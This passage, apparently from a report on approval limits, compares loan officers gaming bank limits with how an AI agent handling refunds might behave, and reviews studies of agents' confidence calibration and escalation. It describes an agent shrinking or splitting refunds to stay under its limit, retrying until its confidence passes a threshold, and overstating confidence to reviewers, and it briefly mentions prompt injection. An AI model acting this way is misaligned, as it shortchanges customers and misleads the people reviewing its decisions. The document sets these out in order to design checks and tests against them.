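The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments of that type divided by the value of all such payments over 90 days. It includes frauds where the provider later recovered the money. If large payments are no more prone to fraud than small ones, multiplying the rate by the limit gives the average fraud on a payment of that size. For cards, this average is never above 15 cents, so the rule roughly caps expected loss. But it is stricter than a constant cap at the highest limit. A card provider that wants to raise its limit from €100 to €500 has to cut its fraud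 rate to a thirteenth of its previous level, although cutting it to a fifth would be enough to keep the expected fraud per payment the same.

A provider must stop using the exemption at a given level if its fraud rate exceeds the maximum for two quarters in a row, and may resume once the rate has been within the maximum for one quarter. It must also check each payment as it happens for signs such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device or malware. A suspicious payment needs authentication even if it is only €20, and a €600 payment can't use this exemption however safe it looks. This resembles the earlier rule in which an agent's track record sets its limit and a score for the individual case can only add reviews.

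The fraud rate counts payments that went through authentication as well as those that skipped it. A low rate therefore partly reflects how well authentication works, and fraud could rise once the provider uses it less. An agent's record could have the same flaw. If reviewers caught most of its errors, the agent would look better than it is, unless the shop recorded what it proposed before each review.

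These limits have applied since September 2019. In 2023, the European Commission proposed payment legislation that provides for new technical standards on authentication, so the figures could change.

### How much of this applies to an agent

Banking practice supports starting with the amount and then adjusting for risk, as long as the evidence about risk doesn't come only from the person proposing the loan. Size was the most common factor in the FDIC's survey and part of the Argentine bank's formula, and it sets the outer limit of the European exemption. Financial ratios, independent ratings and measured fraud then raise or lower the scrutiny a case gets. None of these examples lets proposers raise their own limit by saying they are certain. However, the FDIC didn't list an officer's confidence as a factor in its survey, so the results can't show how often banks informally consider it. A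 common practice also doesn't necessarily reduce losses, and banks may keep some approvals mainly because their supervisors expect them.

Some reasons for the ladder apply only to people. A loan officer may earn more by lending more, and a second signature guards against that. An agent earns no bonus, although its training may have rewarded it for completing tasks. Officers also know that signing a bad loan could damage their careers. The shop can't discipline its agent that way, so it needs to hold a member of staff responsible for the limit.

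Seniority matters in a bank partly because people who have seen more loans go wrong tend to judge new ones better. One theory that Liberti and colleagues consider is that a hierarchy passes the hardest questions to the ablest people. When a shop reviews its AI agent's decisions, a person who can phone the supplier adds more than a second copy of the same model, which adds little because it will often make the same mistakes as the first.

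Banks also have reasons for delegating to officers that don't apply to software. Another theory the researchers discuss is that officers put more effort into learning about borrowers if they know they will make the decision. An agent will look up an order just as thoroughly if someone else makes the final decision. Banks also let officers decide because much of what they learn in a meeting, such as whether the owner seems to understand the business, is hard to convey in a form. An agent's conversation with a customer is already in writing, so the shop can send all of it to the reviewer.

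The biggest practical differences between a bank and the shop are speed and volume. More than three-quarters of the FDIC's banks can approve a small, simple loan within a week, and a very large or complex one can take four to six weeks. Few customers would wait that long for a refund, so the shop will want far fewer approval levels than a bank. It will also need to cap the number of refunds its agent can make, a kind of limit that many banks can do without. In *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, a respondent told the EBA that capping the number of loans an employee may approve was not a meaningful way to control risk, because the number depends on the amount of business. That may be true of an employee who handles a few applications a day, but not of an agent that can make hundreds of refunds.

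## How loan officers behave near and above their approval limits

An approval limit can also change how a loan officer works. Suppose an officer can approve $100,000 and a bakery asks for $110,000. The officer could persuade the bakery to take $100,000 so that the decision stays with them. They could send the application to a senior officer and make the bakery look safer than it is. Or they could spend less time learning about the bakery, because someone else will decide anyway. If a shop's agent exaggerated safety in the same way, it would overstate its confidence in payments too large for it to make alone.

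### Shrinking the loan to fit the limit

If officers often shrink loans, the bank's records should show bunching, an unusual cluster of loans just below the limit. Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, looked for bunching at a large state-owned Indian bank with about 2,000 branches. In their example of how it could arise, a borrower with no credit history asks for 550,000 rupees (about $12,000), but the branch manager can approve only 500,000. The manager has looked into the borrower and believes the loan is sound. That judgement is hard to convey in a file, so the regional office would probably refuse. The manager therefore offers 500,000 rupees, and the borrower accepts.

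Speed gave borrowers another reason to accept. A branch took about 10 days to assess an application, while an outside office took about two months because the files went by post.

Skrastins and Vig found no cluster of loan sizes near managers' approval limits. They compared loans near the old limit before and after some branches received a more senior manager with a higher limit, and detected no difference in size. If managers had been cutting loans to fit the old limit, loans would have clustered just below it before the change, and the cluster should have faded afterward. The bumps in the data were at round numbers such as 450,000 and 550,000.

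This makes widespread shrinking unlikely, but the test could have missed occasional cases. The average loan was 56,000 rupees, about a ninth of the 500,000-rupee limit in the example, and most branches had limits more than twice as high. The managers also had little reason to push doubtful loans through, because loan volume had little direct effect on their pay and the bank held them responsible for defaults for up to three years after they moved to another branch.

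### Changing the data to pass a cut-off

Bunching did appear at a European bank where officers had more to gain. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans there. This bank's cut-off applied to the borrower's rating instead of the loan amount. The officer entered facts such as income and debts, and software rated the application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected it if the rating was worse than the cut-off. The officer could not overrule the software but could change the entries and try again. Officers earned a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid.

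In one case, a customer wanted €4,000. The officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000, and the software rejected the application by one notch. The officer then raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which was enough to pass. Next the officer corrected the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer changed the figure back to €10,000 and granted the loan.

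In January 2009, during the financial crisis, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' targets unchanged. The extra attempts then shifted to the new cut-off.

| | May to December 2008 | January 2009 to June 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst rating the bank accepted | 14 | 11 |
| Average attempts if the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average attempts if the first rating failed by one notch | 3.23 | 2.76 |
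| Default rate at the cut-off after one or two attempts | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| Default rate at the cut-off after three or more attempts | 12.2% | 10.1% |

An honest officer might also check the entries more carefully after a rejection, but honest corrections should not make a loan more likely to default than others with the same final rating. Loans that just passed after many attempts did default more often, while at other ratings the number of attempts made no significant difference. The first rating helped predict defaults, but the later change in it did not. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version, estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

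Staff may also change the data to keep a decision for themselves. Thomas Mosk studied this at a large European bank for his doctoral thesis and summarised the results in the Dutch economics magazine ESB (2014). Staff entered information about small businesses into a system that assigned each decision either to them or to a risk manager. They could re-enter an application with different information until the system assigned them the decision. Mosk measured how often the assigned decision-maker changed between the first and last attempts. This manipulation increased after the bank took away staff's authority over some applications.

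Several differences could explain why the Indian bank had no bunching. A manager there could shrink a loan only if the borrower would accept less money. At the bank that Berg and colleagues studied, an officer could leave out one of the customer's debts without reducing the loan. The officer also learned at once whether the change had worked, earned a bonus for the loan and had no responsibility for it afterwards. The banks differed in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered most.

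A confidence threshold for an agent has the same weakness as these rating systems, because the agent supplies the figure that determines its own authority. The threshold can fail even if the agent does not manipulate that figure. Suppose an agent's stated confidence in a refund varies randomly between attempts and passes a 95% threshold 30% of the time. If the agent tries again after each failure, it has an 83% chance of passing within five attempts, since 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> is about 0.83. The shop can prevent this by recording one confidence figure after the agent finishes its research and ignoring any higher figure from a later attempt. If the agent finds new evidence, a reviewer can decide whether it justifies another attempt.

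### Inflating the case sent upward

The theory of strategic communication covers cases where one person has information, another makes the decision, and they want different outcomes. Suppose each extra notch on a borrower's final rating is worth $20 to a loan officer. Exaggerating by x notches costs the officer $20x<sup>2</sup> in effort and the risk of getting caught. The officer's net gain is 20x − 20x<sup>2</sup>, which is highest at half a notch.

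A senior officer who understands this will subtract half a notch from every proposed rating. The final ratings are then right on average, but loan officers still have a reason to exaggerate, because the senior officer would subtract half a notch from an honest proposal too. If loan officers differ in how much they exaggerate, subtracting the same amount from everyone will leave some ratings too high and others too low.

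Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, tested this theory with 10,568 ratings of small businesses by 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks. The ratings ran from 1 (most likely to default) to 8 (least likely). The banks all used the same procedure:

1. Software scores the client's accounts, age and repayment history.
2. The loan officer answers seven questions on matters such as the quality of the management and the outlook for the industry.
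3. The software combines the score and the answers into a rating.
4. The loan officer can override that rating in either direction but must give reasons in writing.
5. If the rating needs approval, a credit officer reads the file and accepts the proposed rating or changes it.

Whether a rating needed approval depended on the loan officer's rank and on how much the bank stood to lose if the client defaulted. Loan officers could see the rules, so they knew in advance who would decide. Their pay and promotion depended partly on how much they lent, but credit officers' pay and promotion did not.

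Loan officers proposed ratings about 0.2 notches higher when they needed approval. They contributed about as much to the ratings either way, as they were about equally likely to answer the seven questions with something other than "average" and to override the software. Credit officers lowered the ratings they reviewed by 0.12 notches on average, so they probably removed only part of the inflation. They reversed about one override in six but made no detectable correction for generous answers to the questions.

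More experienced officers, meaning those with more than about 22 earlier ratings (the study's median), relied more on the answers. The table shows how much higher, in notches, officers rated a client when they needed approval.

| How the officer raised the rating | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the seven questions | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Overrides | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.20 |

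A credit officer can easily spot an override but can't easily check whether a bakery's management is average or above average. Similarly, someone reviewing an AI agent's work can compare an invoice with an order, but may have no way to check a statement that the supplier seemed reliable or that the agent was 98% sure.

The evidence for inflation is limited, even with 10,568 ratings. At five of the banks, nearly all ratings needed approval or nearly none did, so much of the comparison is between banks, which may differ in other ways. At the only bank with many ratings of both kinds, the estimated inflation was 0.09 notches after accounting for the officers' experience, which could be due to chance. Brown and colleagues also cite Mosk's thesis as finding less manipulation after staff lost authority, but Mosk's own summary reports more manipulation.

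Inflated ratings can still be informative. Two of the banks supplied default data, covering 3,889 ratings and 161 defaults. The loan officers' adjustments predicted defaults about as well when the officers needed approval as when they didn't, so the officers still tended to upgrade the safer clients. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relationship with defaults. Brown and colleagues conclude that requiring approval did not make the ratings more accurate, though with so few defaults they could have missed a modest improvement.

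The need for approval therefore seems to have harmed calibration more than discrimination. If approval requirements affected an agent the same way, its confidence in escalated payments would be too high but could still help a reviewer decide which payments to check first.

### Pay can change an honest assessment

Paying loan officers by volume can make lending worse even without an approval limit. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a company that switched some loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on how much they lent. Loan origination rates rose by 31%, loans became 15% larger and default rates rose by 28%. The officers' recommendations had more influence on approvals but were no more informative.

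Officers paid to approve loans may also come to see loans as safer than they are. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2012), bank loan officers in India made more than 14,000 decisions on real loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers rewarded for approving loans rated the risk up to 0.3 standard deviations more favourably, although the ratings had no effect on their pay. They were too generous even on measures based on hard figures, such as how easily a business could cover its interest payments.

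Cole and colleagues suggest that the officers found it uncomfortable to think badly of loans they had a reason to approve. If so, the officers may have believed their inflated ratings. An agent's confidence could also be inaccurate even when a shop finds no sign of deception.

### Gathering less information

Economists have two main explanations for why adding a manager might reduce the information behind a decision. In one, people make less effort if someone may overrule them. Suppose visiting a loan applicant's bakery takes $100 worth of effort and brings the loan officer a benefit of $120 if the officer's decision stands. If there is a 10% chance that a manager will overrule the decision, the expected benefit is $108, and the visit is still worthwhile. At 25%, the expected benefit falls to $90, and the officer stays in the office. In the other explanation, everyone works just as hard,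 but information gets lost as it passes from one person to another.

Skrastins and Vig tested whether an extra layer of management harms lending at an Indian bank. The bank upgraded a branch if its loans and deposits stayed above a set level for two years. The upgrade brought in a more senior manager, who could approve larger loans and overrule junior managers on smaller ones. They looked at new borrowers' loans of up to 500,000 rupees, which a junior manager could approve before and after an upgrade. About 500 branches moved up or down a level between 1999 and 2006.

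An extra layer had these effects on the smaller loans:

- New lending fell by 9.9%, with fewer borrowers and smaller loans.
- The share of lending that was more than 60 days late within a year rose by 1.4 percentage points, about a third of the average of 4.2%.
- The return on loans fell by one percentage point, from an average of 7%.
- Loan sizes became more alike, which suggests that managers were distinguishing less between good and bad borrowers.

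Larger loans changed in the opposite direction. An upgrade let the branch approve these loans itself instead of sending them to an outside office. The chance that a branch made at least one such loan in a quarter rose by 3.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth, and the terms became more varied. This supports the idea that decisions improve when they are made closer to the borrower. But the gains on large loans were too small to make up for the losses on small ones, and the branch's overall return on retail loans fell by 0.4 percentage points.

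The evidence is weaker for branches that lost a layer of management. Their lending did not improve significantly, perhaps because the bank was slow to move surplus staff elsewhere. Upgraded branches also gained junior staff, so the senior manager was not the only change. Replacing a manager without changing the branch's level had no detectable effect, so the results are less likely to have come simply from having a new manager. The study can't show whether the extra layer reduced effort or caused information to be lost on the way up. It also doesn't show that the upgrades were bad for the bank as a whole, because regional offices had more time for other work.

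At an Italian bank, the use of collateral grew less where loan officers had been given more authority, which is consistent with the results for larger loans. In 2005, the bank doubled the amount that officers at five branches could approve, from €150,000 to €300,000. Bellucci, Borisov and Zazzaro (2023), in *Authority, Information, and Credit Terms*, followed 48 credit lines that came under the local officers' authority as a result. The share secured by collateral rose from 40% to 50%. Among credit lines of similar size at other branches, the share rose by 14 percentage points more, from 34% to 58%.

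Bellucci and colleagues think the officers used their own knowledge of the borrowers in place of some collateral. The officers probably knew more about borrowers who had dealt with the bank for longer or were closer to the branch, and the effect was stronger for these borrowers. However, 48 credit lines is a small group, and the officers may instead have asked for less collateral because they became more lenient.

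An extra manager did less harm in Indian states with more corruption. The share of people who had paid a bribe for banking services ranged from 1.2% in West Bengal to 39.2% in Bihar. Skrastins and Vig's estimates imply that the harm to returns disappears when that share reaches about 26%, and the harm to repayment disappears at about 31%. Adding a manager may lose some information, but it also makes it harder for a corrupt officer to sell an approval.

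For an agent, the closest parallel to a bribe is a prompt injection, because in both cases an outsider influences the proposal. A shop therefore has more reason to accept the drawbacks of review when its agent has read an invoice from an unknown supplier than when the agent has used only the shop's own records.

### Which effects could carry over to agents

Most of these effects depend on incentives, private information or some knowledge of the limit. An agent's training and how the shop sets it up can create similar conditions.

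| Behaviour | Reward for getting the action through | Information the reviewer can't easily check | Knowledge of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking or splitting a payment | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, perhaps learned from rejections |
| Changing data to pass a cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps learned from rejections |
| Inflating the case for a reviewer | Yes | Yes | Only that a reviewer will decide |
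| Gathering less information | No, but gathering it must be costly | Not necessarily | Only that someone else may decide |

Training can take the place of volume pay. Hathidara's method rewards a stated confidence c by an amount that is highest on average when c equals the true chance of success, p. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.2 for each approved action, and reviewers approve actions with a probability equal to c. The part of the average reward that depends on c is then

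0.2c − (c − p)<sup>2</sup>,

which is highest when c = p + 0.1. An agent with a 70% chance of being right would get the highest reward by stating 80%. The training would have produced the same kind of exaggeration as the loan officer's bonus. Leaving approval out of the reward removes this particular incentive, although training on finished tasks could still favour actions that reviewers tend to approve.

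Private information is easier to deal with, because the shop can send the reviewer the agent's whole conversation and the records it used. This helps only if the reviewer reads them. If a busy reviewer sees only the agent's three-line summary, the agent controls what the reviewer knows about the case. Separate software could instead show the original request, the order and any recent change to the supplier's bank details.

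Records seem to help in banks too. When the Indian bank added a manager, late payments rose less among repeat borrowers than among new ones, and the rise among repeat borrowers could have been due to chance. The bank already had a history for these borrowers, so it relied less on what one officer could pass on. Returns on their loans still fell, so the records did not fully solve the problem.

An agent may do less research if its developer penalises long tasks or limits the number of searches. The shop can reduce this risk by requiring the same checks on every payment, whether or not a reviewer will see it. For an invoice, the checks might include finding the order, confirming delivery and comparing the bank details with those on earlier invoices.

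The shop can also leave the limit out of the agent's instructions and enforce it in separate software. The agent would state its confidence before the software checks whether the payment needs approval. At the Swiss banks, by contrast, loan officers could predict whether a credit officer would see the rating. Hiding the limit only partly solves the problem, because the agent may still infer that a $5,000 invoice will go to a reviewer. If it can try different amounts, it will also learn the limit from the rejections.

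Shrinking a payment may be the easiest way for a shop's agent to avoid its approval limit. Suppose a customer asks for a $120 refund and the agent can pay anything under $100 without approval. It could offer $99 immediately and describe this as the fastest option. If the customer accepts, the task looks complete and the software lets the payment through because it is under the limit, but a customer with a valid claim loses $21. The agent could also avoid the limit by paying $99 now and $21 later. The software should therefore compare the total paid on an order with the amount the customer originally requested, and escalate if the requested amount was over the limit.

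### Testing an agent and using its confidence above the limit

The loan studies can't show how often AI agents respond to limits in these ways, but a shop can test its own agent more directly than the researchers could test loan officers. It could run each of 200 past requests twice without paying out any money, telling the agent in one run that it will act alone and in the other that a reviewer will decide. If the agent's average confidence is 91% when it expects to act alone and 95% when it expects a review, the expectation of review is probably raising the confidence it reports. The shop should repeat the test with several wordings, since a small change to the instructions can also affect stated confidence.

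To test whether the limit makes refunds bunch just below it, the shop could set the limit at $100 for a random half of conversations and $150 for the other half. Refunds may cluster just below $100 because many products cost $99. But if refunds cluster just below $150 only when the limit is $150, the limit is probably affecting what the agent offers.

The shop should also check how accurate the agent's confidence is, separately for payments it makes alone and payments it escalates. Suppose payments the agent marks as 98% likely to be right are right 98% of the time below the limit but only 95% of the time above it. The expected loss on a $5,000 invoice above the limit is then $250, instead of the $100 it would be at 98% accuracy. This difference doesn't prove that the limit caused the overconfidence, because large invoices may also be harder to judge. The shop can help separate the two explanations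 by running the same requests both when the agent expects a review and when it doesn't.

If the shop raises its limit, the old corrections may no longer apply, because invoices that used to go to a reviewer will go straight to payment and the agent may report its confidence in them differently. The shop should keep reviewing a random sample of these invoices until it has enough outcomes under the new limit.

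## Does an agent's stated confidence predict its errors and respond to the stakes?

A shop that relies on its agent's stated confidence assumes the agent will report lower confidence in payments that turn out to be wrong. If the shop also lets the agent decide when to escalate, it assumes the agent will escalate more readily when a mistake would cost more. Researchers have tested both assumptions, though mostly on programming tasks and quiz questions rather than payments.

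### Programming agents expect to succeed far more often than they do

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that usually involve several files. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the agent started, at three points during the work and after it had finished. This copy could read the code but not run the tests. In one version of the final check, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

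| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Calibration error before starting | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Calibration error after finishing | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
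| Calibration error after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Discrimination before starting | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Discrimination after finishing | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 55% | 57% | 64% |

The calibration is very poor, but a shop could correct for that using past outcomes. The low discrimination is the bigger problem, since confidence that didn't predict errors at all would get 50%. These figures are rough because there were only 100 tasks. The 62% for GPT-5.2-Codex could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 75%.

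All three models' confidence estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although the models had less information then. None of the differences is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reading plausible code raises a model's confidence. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the finished code, it raised the estimate to 82%, and the code failed. Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern in web research, where confidence was most useful at the last step. A research agent may have found new evidence by then, whereas the model checking the code had only read it. If the same is true of refunds, a shop should ask for the agent's confidence after a check that could have failed, such as comparing an invoice's bank details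 with earlier ones.

Falling confidence during a task didn't predict failure well either. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it dropped about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Asking several models didn't fix this. Before the work started, all three models agreed on whether the agent would succeed in 87% of tasks, and they were right in only 13% of those.

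### Looking for bugs

Asking a reviewer to look for bugs sometimes uncovered a real fault. One reviewer first gave a one-line change an 85% chance of working. When asked to look for problems, it found that another function would discard the new information, and it lowered its estimate to 25%. The change did fail.

With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the request lowered estimates almost equally for code that worked (11 percentage points) and code that didn't (12). Rescaling the ordinary estimates worked far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. The request lowered the other two models' estimates more for failures than for successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude), which is what a shop would want, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance. The request also raised the cost of a check from $0.23 to $0.52, still a small fraction of the $10 cost of a human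 review.

### Long tasks can make a poor score look good

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had GPT-5.1 state its confidence at every step of 100 tasks on each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks covered online shopping, household chores in a text-based game, and copies of real websites. The model was overconfident on all five, with calibration errors ranging from 0.24 to 0.66.

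Matsnev measured much higher discrimination over whole runs of the household game, but the length of the runs explains it. Multiplying together all the confidence figures from a run separated successes from failures with a discrimination of 90–96%. Replacing every figure with a random number gave 92–94%, and counting the steps gave 96–99%. Long runs usually failed, so any score that fell as a run got longer had high discrimination.

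Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with a predictor based only on the number of steps the agent had taken. In the household game, confidence from the small open model Qwen3.5-9B had a discrimination of 53%, against 76% for the step count. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 29% and 77%, so its confidence was usually higher in runs that failed. Rescaling reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.650 to almost zero, but only by giving nearly every case the same probability. At the first wrong step of a run, stated confidence in the next action was more than 84% for both models.

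The result depends on the task. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered research questions, its runs were short and similar in length, and its confidence predicted errors better than the step count did. Gemini answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large.

A single confidence figure also mixes two kinds of doubt. The agent may be unsure which lamp the customer means or whether the refund policy covers it. Asking the customer would settle the first, while a reviewer could help with the second. Matsnev therefore asked models to rate how incomplete the request was separately from their confidence. This improved their decisions about when to ask for details, but GPT-5.1 still asked in only about one in ten of the shopping tasks with missing details.

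### What newer models might change

In *READY or Not*, the medical audit study described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5's confidence was useful for ranking cases, so the near-random results on programming don't apply to every kind of task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on two benchmarks, compared with 38 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

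Stronger models will probably have smaller gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, if only because an agent that is right 98% of the time can't overestimate itself by more than two points. But even small gaps can change decisions under the expected-loss rule. If an agent states 99.5% confidence and is right 98% of the time, the expected loss on a $1,000 payment is $20, not the $5 its stated confidence implies. A $10 review would then be worth its cost, but a rule relying on the agent's stated confidence would skip it.

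### RiskEval

An agent with accurate confidence might still ignore the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RiskEval. The prompt gives the scoring rule, under which a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. The model then answers or abstains, and states its confidence. The researchers varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

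As with the exam described earlier, each penalty implies a confidence threshold, here λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100.

The researchers tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and, hardest of all, Humanity's Last Exam. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On the hardest set, GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 67%, well below the level needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference to any of them.

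Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either. It shouldn't, because the chance that a refund is correct doesn't depend on what a mistake would cost. A shop can therefore take the confidence figure from the model and apply the costs itself.

Wang and colleagues tried this by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence afterwards. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties (λ) of 10 and above, divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. Refusing every question would score zero.

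| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning version) | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning version) | −0.79 | −0.37 |

All ten models scored better with the outside threshold, but none did better than refusing everything. Too many wrong answers had very high confidence and passed the threshold. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero, the score for refusing everything, partly because its stated confidence was the lowest, at 51% on average, so the threshold removed most of its answers. On the graduate-level science questions, which the models could often answer, most scores were already positive and the threshold raised them. GPT-5 mini's average over all penalties rose from 0.25 to 0.32.

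### The wording of the option to abstain

Models abstain if the prompt offers the option in the right words. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The prompt states a threshold, such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.75, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

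The main experiments used twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four families at three stages of training each. The table shows how often, on average, they abstained on 500 short factual questions with different prompts.

| Prompt | Abstained |
|---|---|
| The rule at 75%, in the original wording | 20% |
| The rule as point penalties for wrong answers | 24% |
| Two other paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
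| The original rule and a request to keep the reply short | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| The original rule and an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

Changing the threshold had little effect by comparison. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" instruction and by 5.5 points without it. On average, a version declined to answer 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. A model whose confidence in its answer stayed the same could not do this and still follow the rule.

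To test whether the models failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon gave them the probability. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, a model should give it when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where following this rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

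These models are small, and Moon's review of earlier work shows that larger ones respond more. In a test by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by always abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence influences whether a model abstains and that large models partly follow a stated threshold. But GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when it needed to be only 10% sure.

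In other experiments, too, the way a prompt presented abstention mattered more than the penalty. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, so that abstaining was always best. They combined penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points with three ways of explaining that the model could abstain, and the explanation had more effect than the size of the penalty. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, multiplied the penalty for GPT-5 mini by 100, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose only from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 cut that share to 28.5%. The model still answered some questions, even though abstaining then earned 40 times as much as a right answer.

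A shop that adds "be careful with large payments" to its agent's instructions may therefore see more escalations without getting the right ones. The shop should test whether the agent escalates a $5,000 invoice more readily than an otherwise identical one for $50, because the total number of escalations can't show this.

### Agents that choose between acting and asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested a model on decisions closer to those in a shop, including loan approvals and hotel bookings. They told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule had been on similar cases, had it make a prediction, and then asked it whether to go ahead or escalate.

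With no information about costs, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. This halfway point differed by 25 points between two Qwen models. A shop that replaces its model with another from the same family could therefore change how often its agent escalates, even if the instructions stay the same.

The researchers then told two models that a wrong decision costs four times as much as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice.

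| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated | 62% | 65% |
| Cost stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning, no cost stated | 62% | 73% |
| More reasoning, cost stated | 79% | 87% |

This is a better result than RiskEval's, even though RiskEval also included reasoning models. One likely reason is that these models were given a probability and were asked separately whether to escalate. Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation raised its score to nearly 100%, including on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, typically 75–85%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but at the same cost ratio it made the right choice only 48–68% of the time.

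Models can also ask for help too often. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a model could answer a question itself or take a score deduction to get an expert's answer. At the largest deduction, even a correct expert answer scored −0.5 or less, while the model's own wrong answer scored 0. The seven open models in the main experiment still asked the expert in 21–94% of cases. The researchers also tested 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 16 of them asked for help more than half the time at that deduction.

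These models were more likely to ask the expert for help when they were less confident, but they largely ignored the expert's stated accuracy. Raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests for free help by at least 42 percentage points. The actual change ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. An agent like this could send reviewers many cases that they can judge no better than the agent can.

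### Applying the threshold outside the model

The practical answer is for the model to supply a probability and for other software to compare it with the costs. In a separate experiment by You and colleagues, eight open models answered trivia questions or passed them to a larger model that was right 64% of the time. With all the answers held fixed, an outside rule that picked the source with the higher expected score earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices.

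Putting the expected scores into the prompt worked much less well. In one set of tests, it lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers by 6 to 36 percentage points. This is another reason to keep the calculation out of the agent's instructions.

For these small models and trivia questions, the outside rule worked equally well when it ignored the model's confidence in each answer and used its overall accuracy on earlier questions. A shop should therefore check whether stated confidence works better than the error rate for each type of request before adding the extra complexity.

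An outside threshold also depends on the questions used to calibrate the model's confidence. Moon took each model's probability for the word "True" as its confidence and rescaled it using questions with known answers. The system became more cautious as the threshold rose, answering 46% of questions at 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at 50%, but had little or no advantage at the stricter thresholds. When Moon fitted the rescaling on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set, the system answered too often at 75% and scored worse than if it had refused every question.

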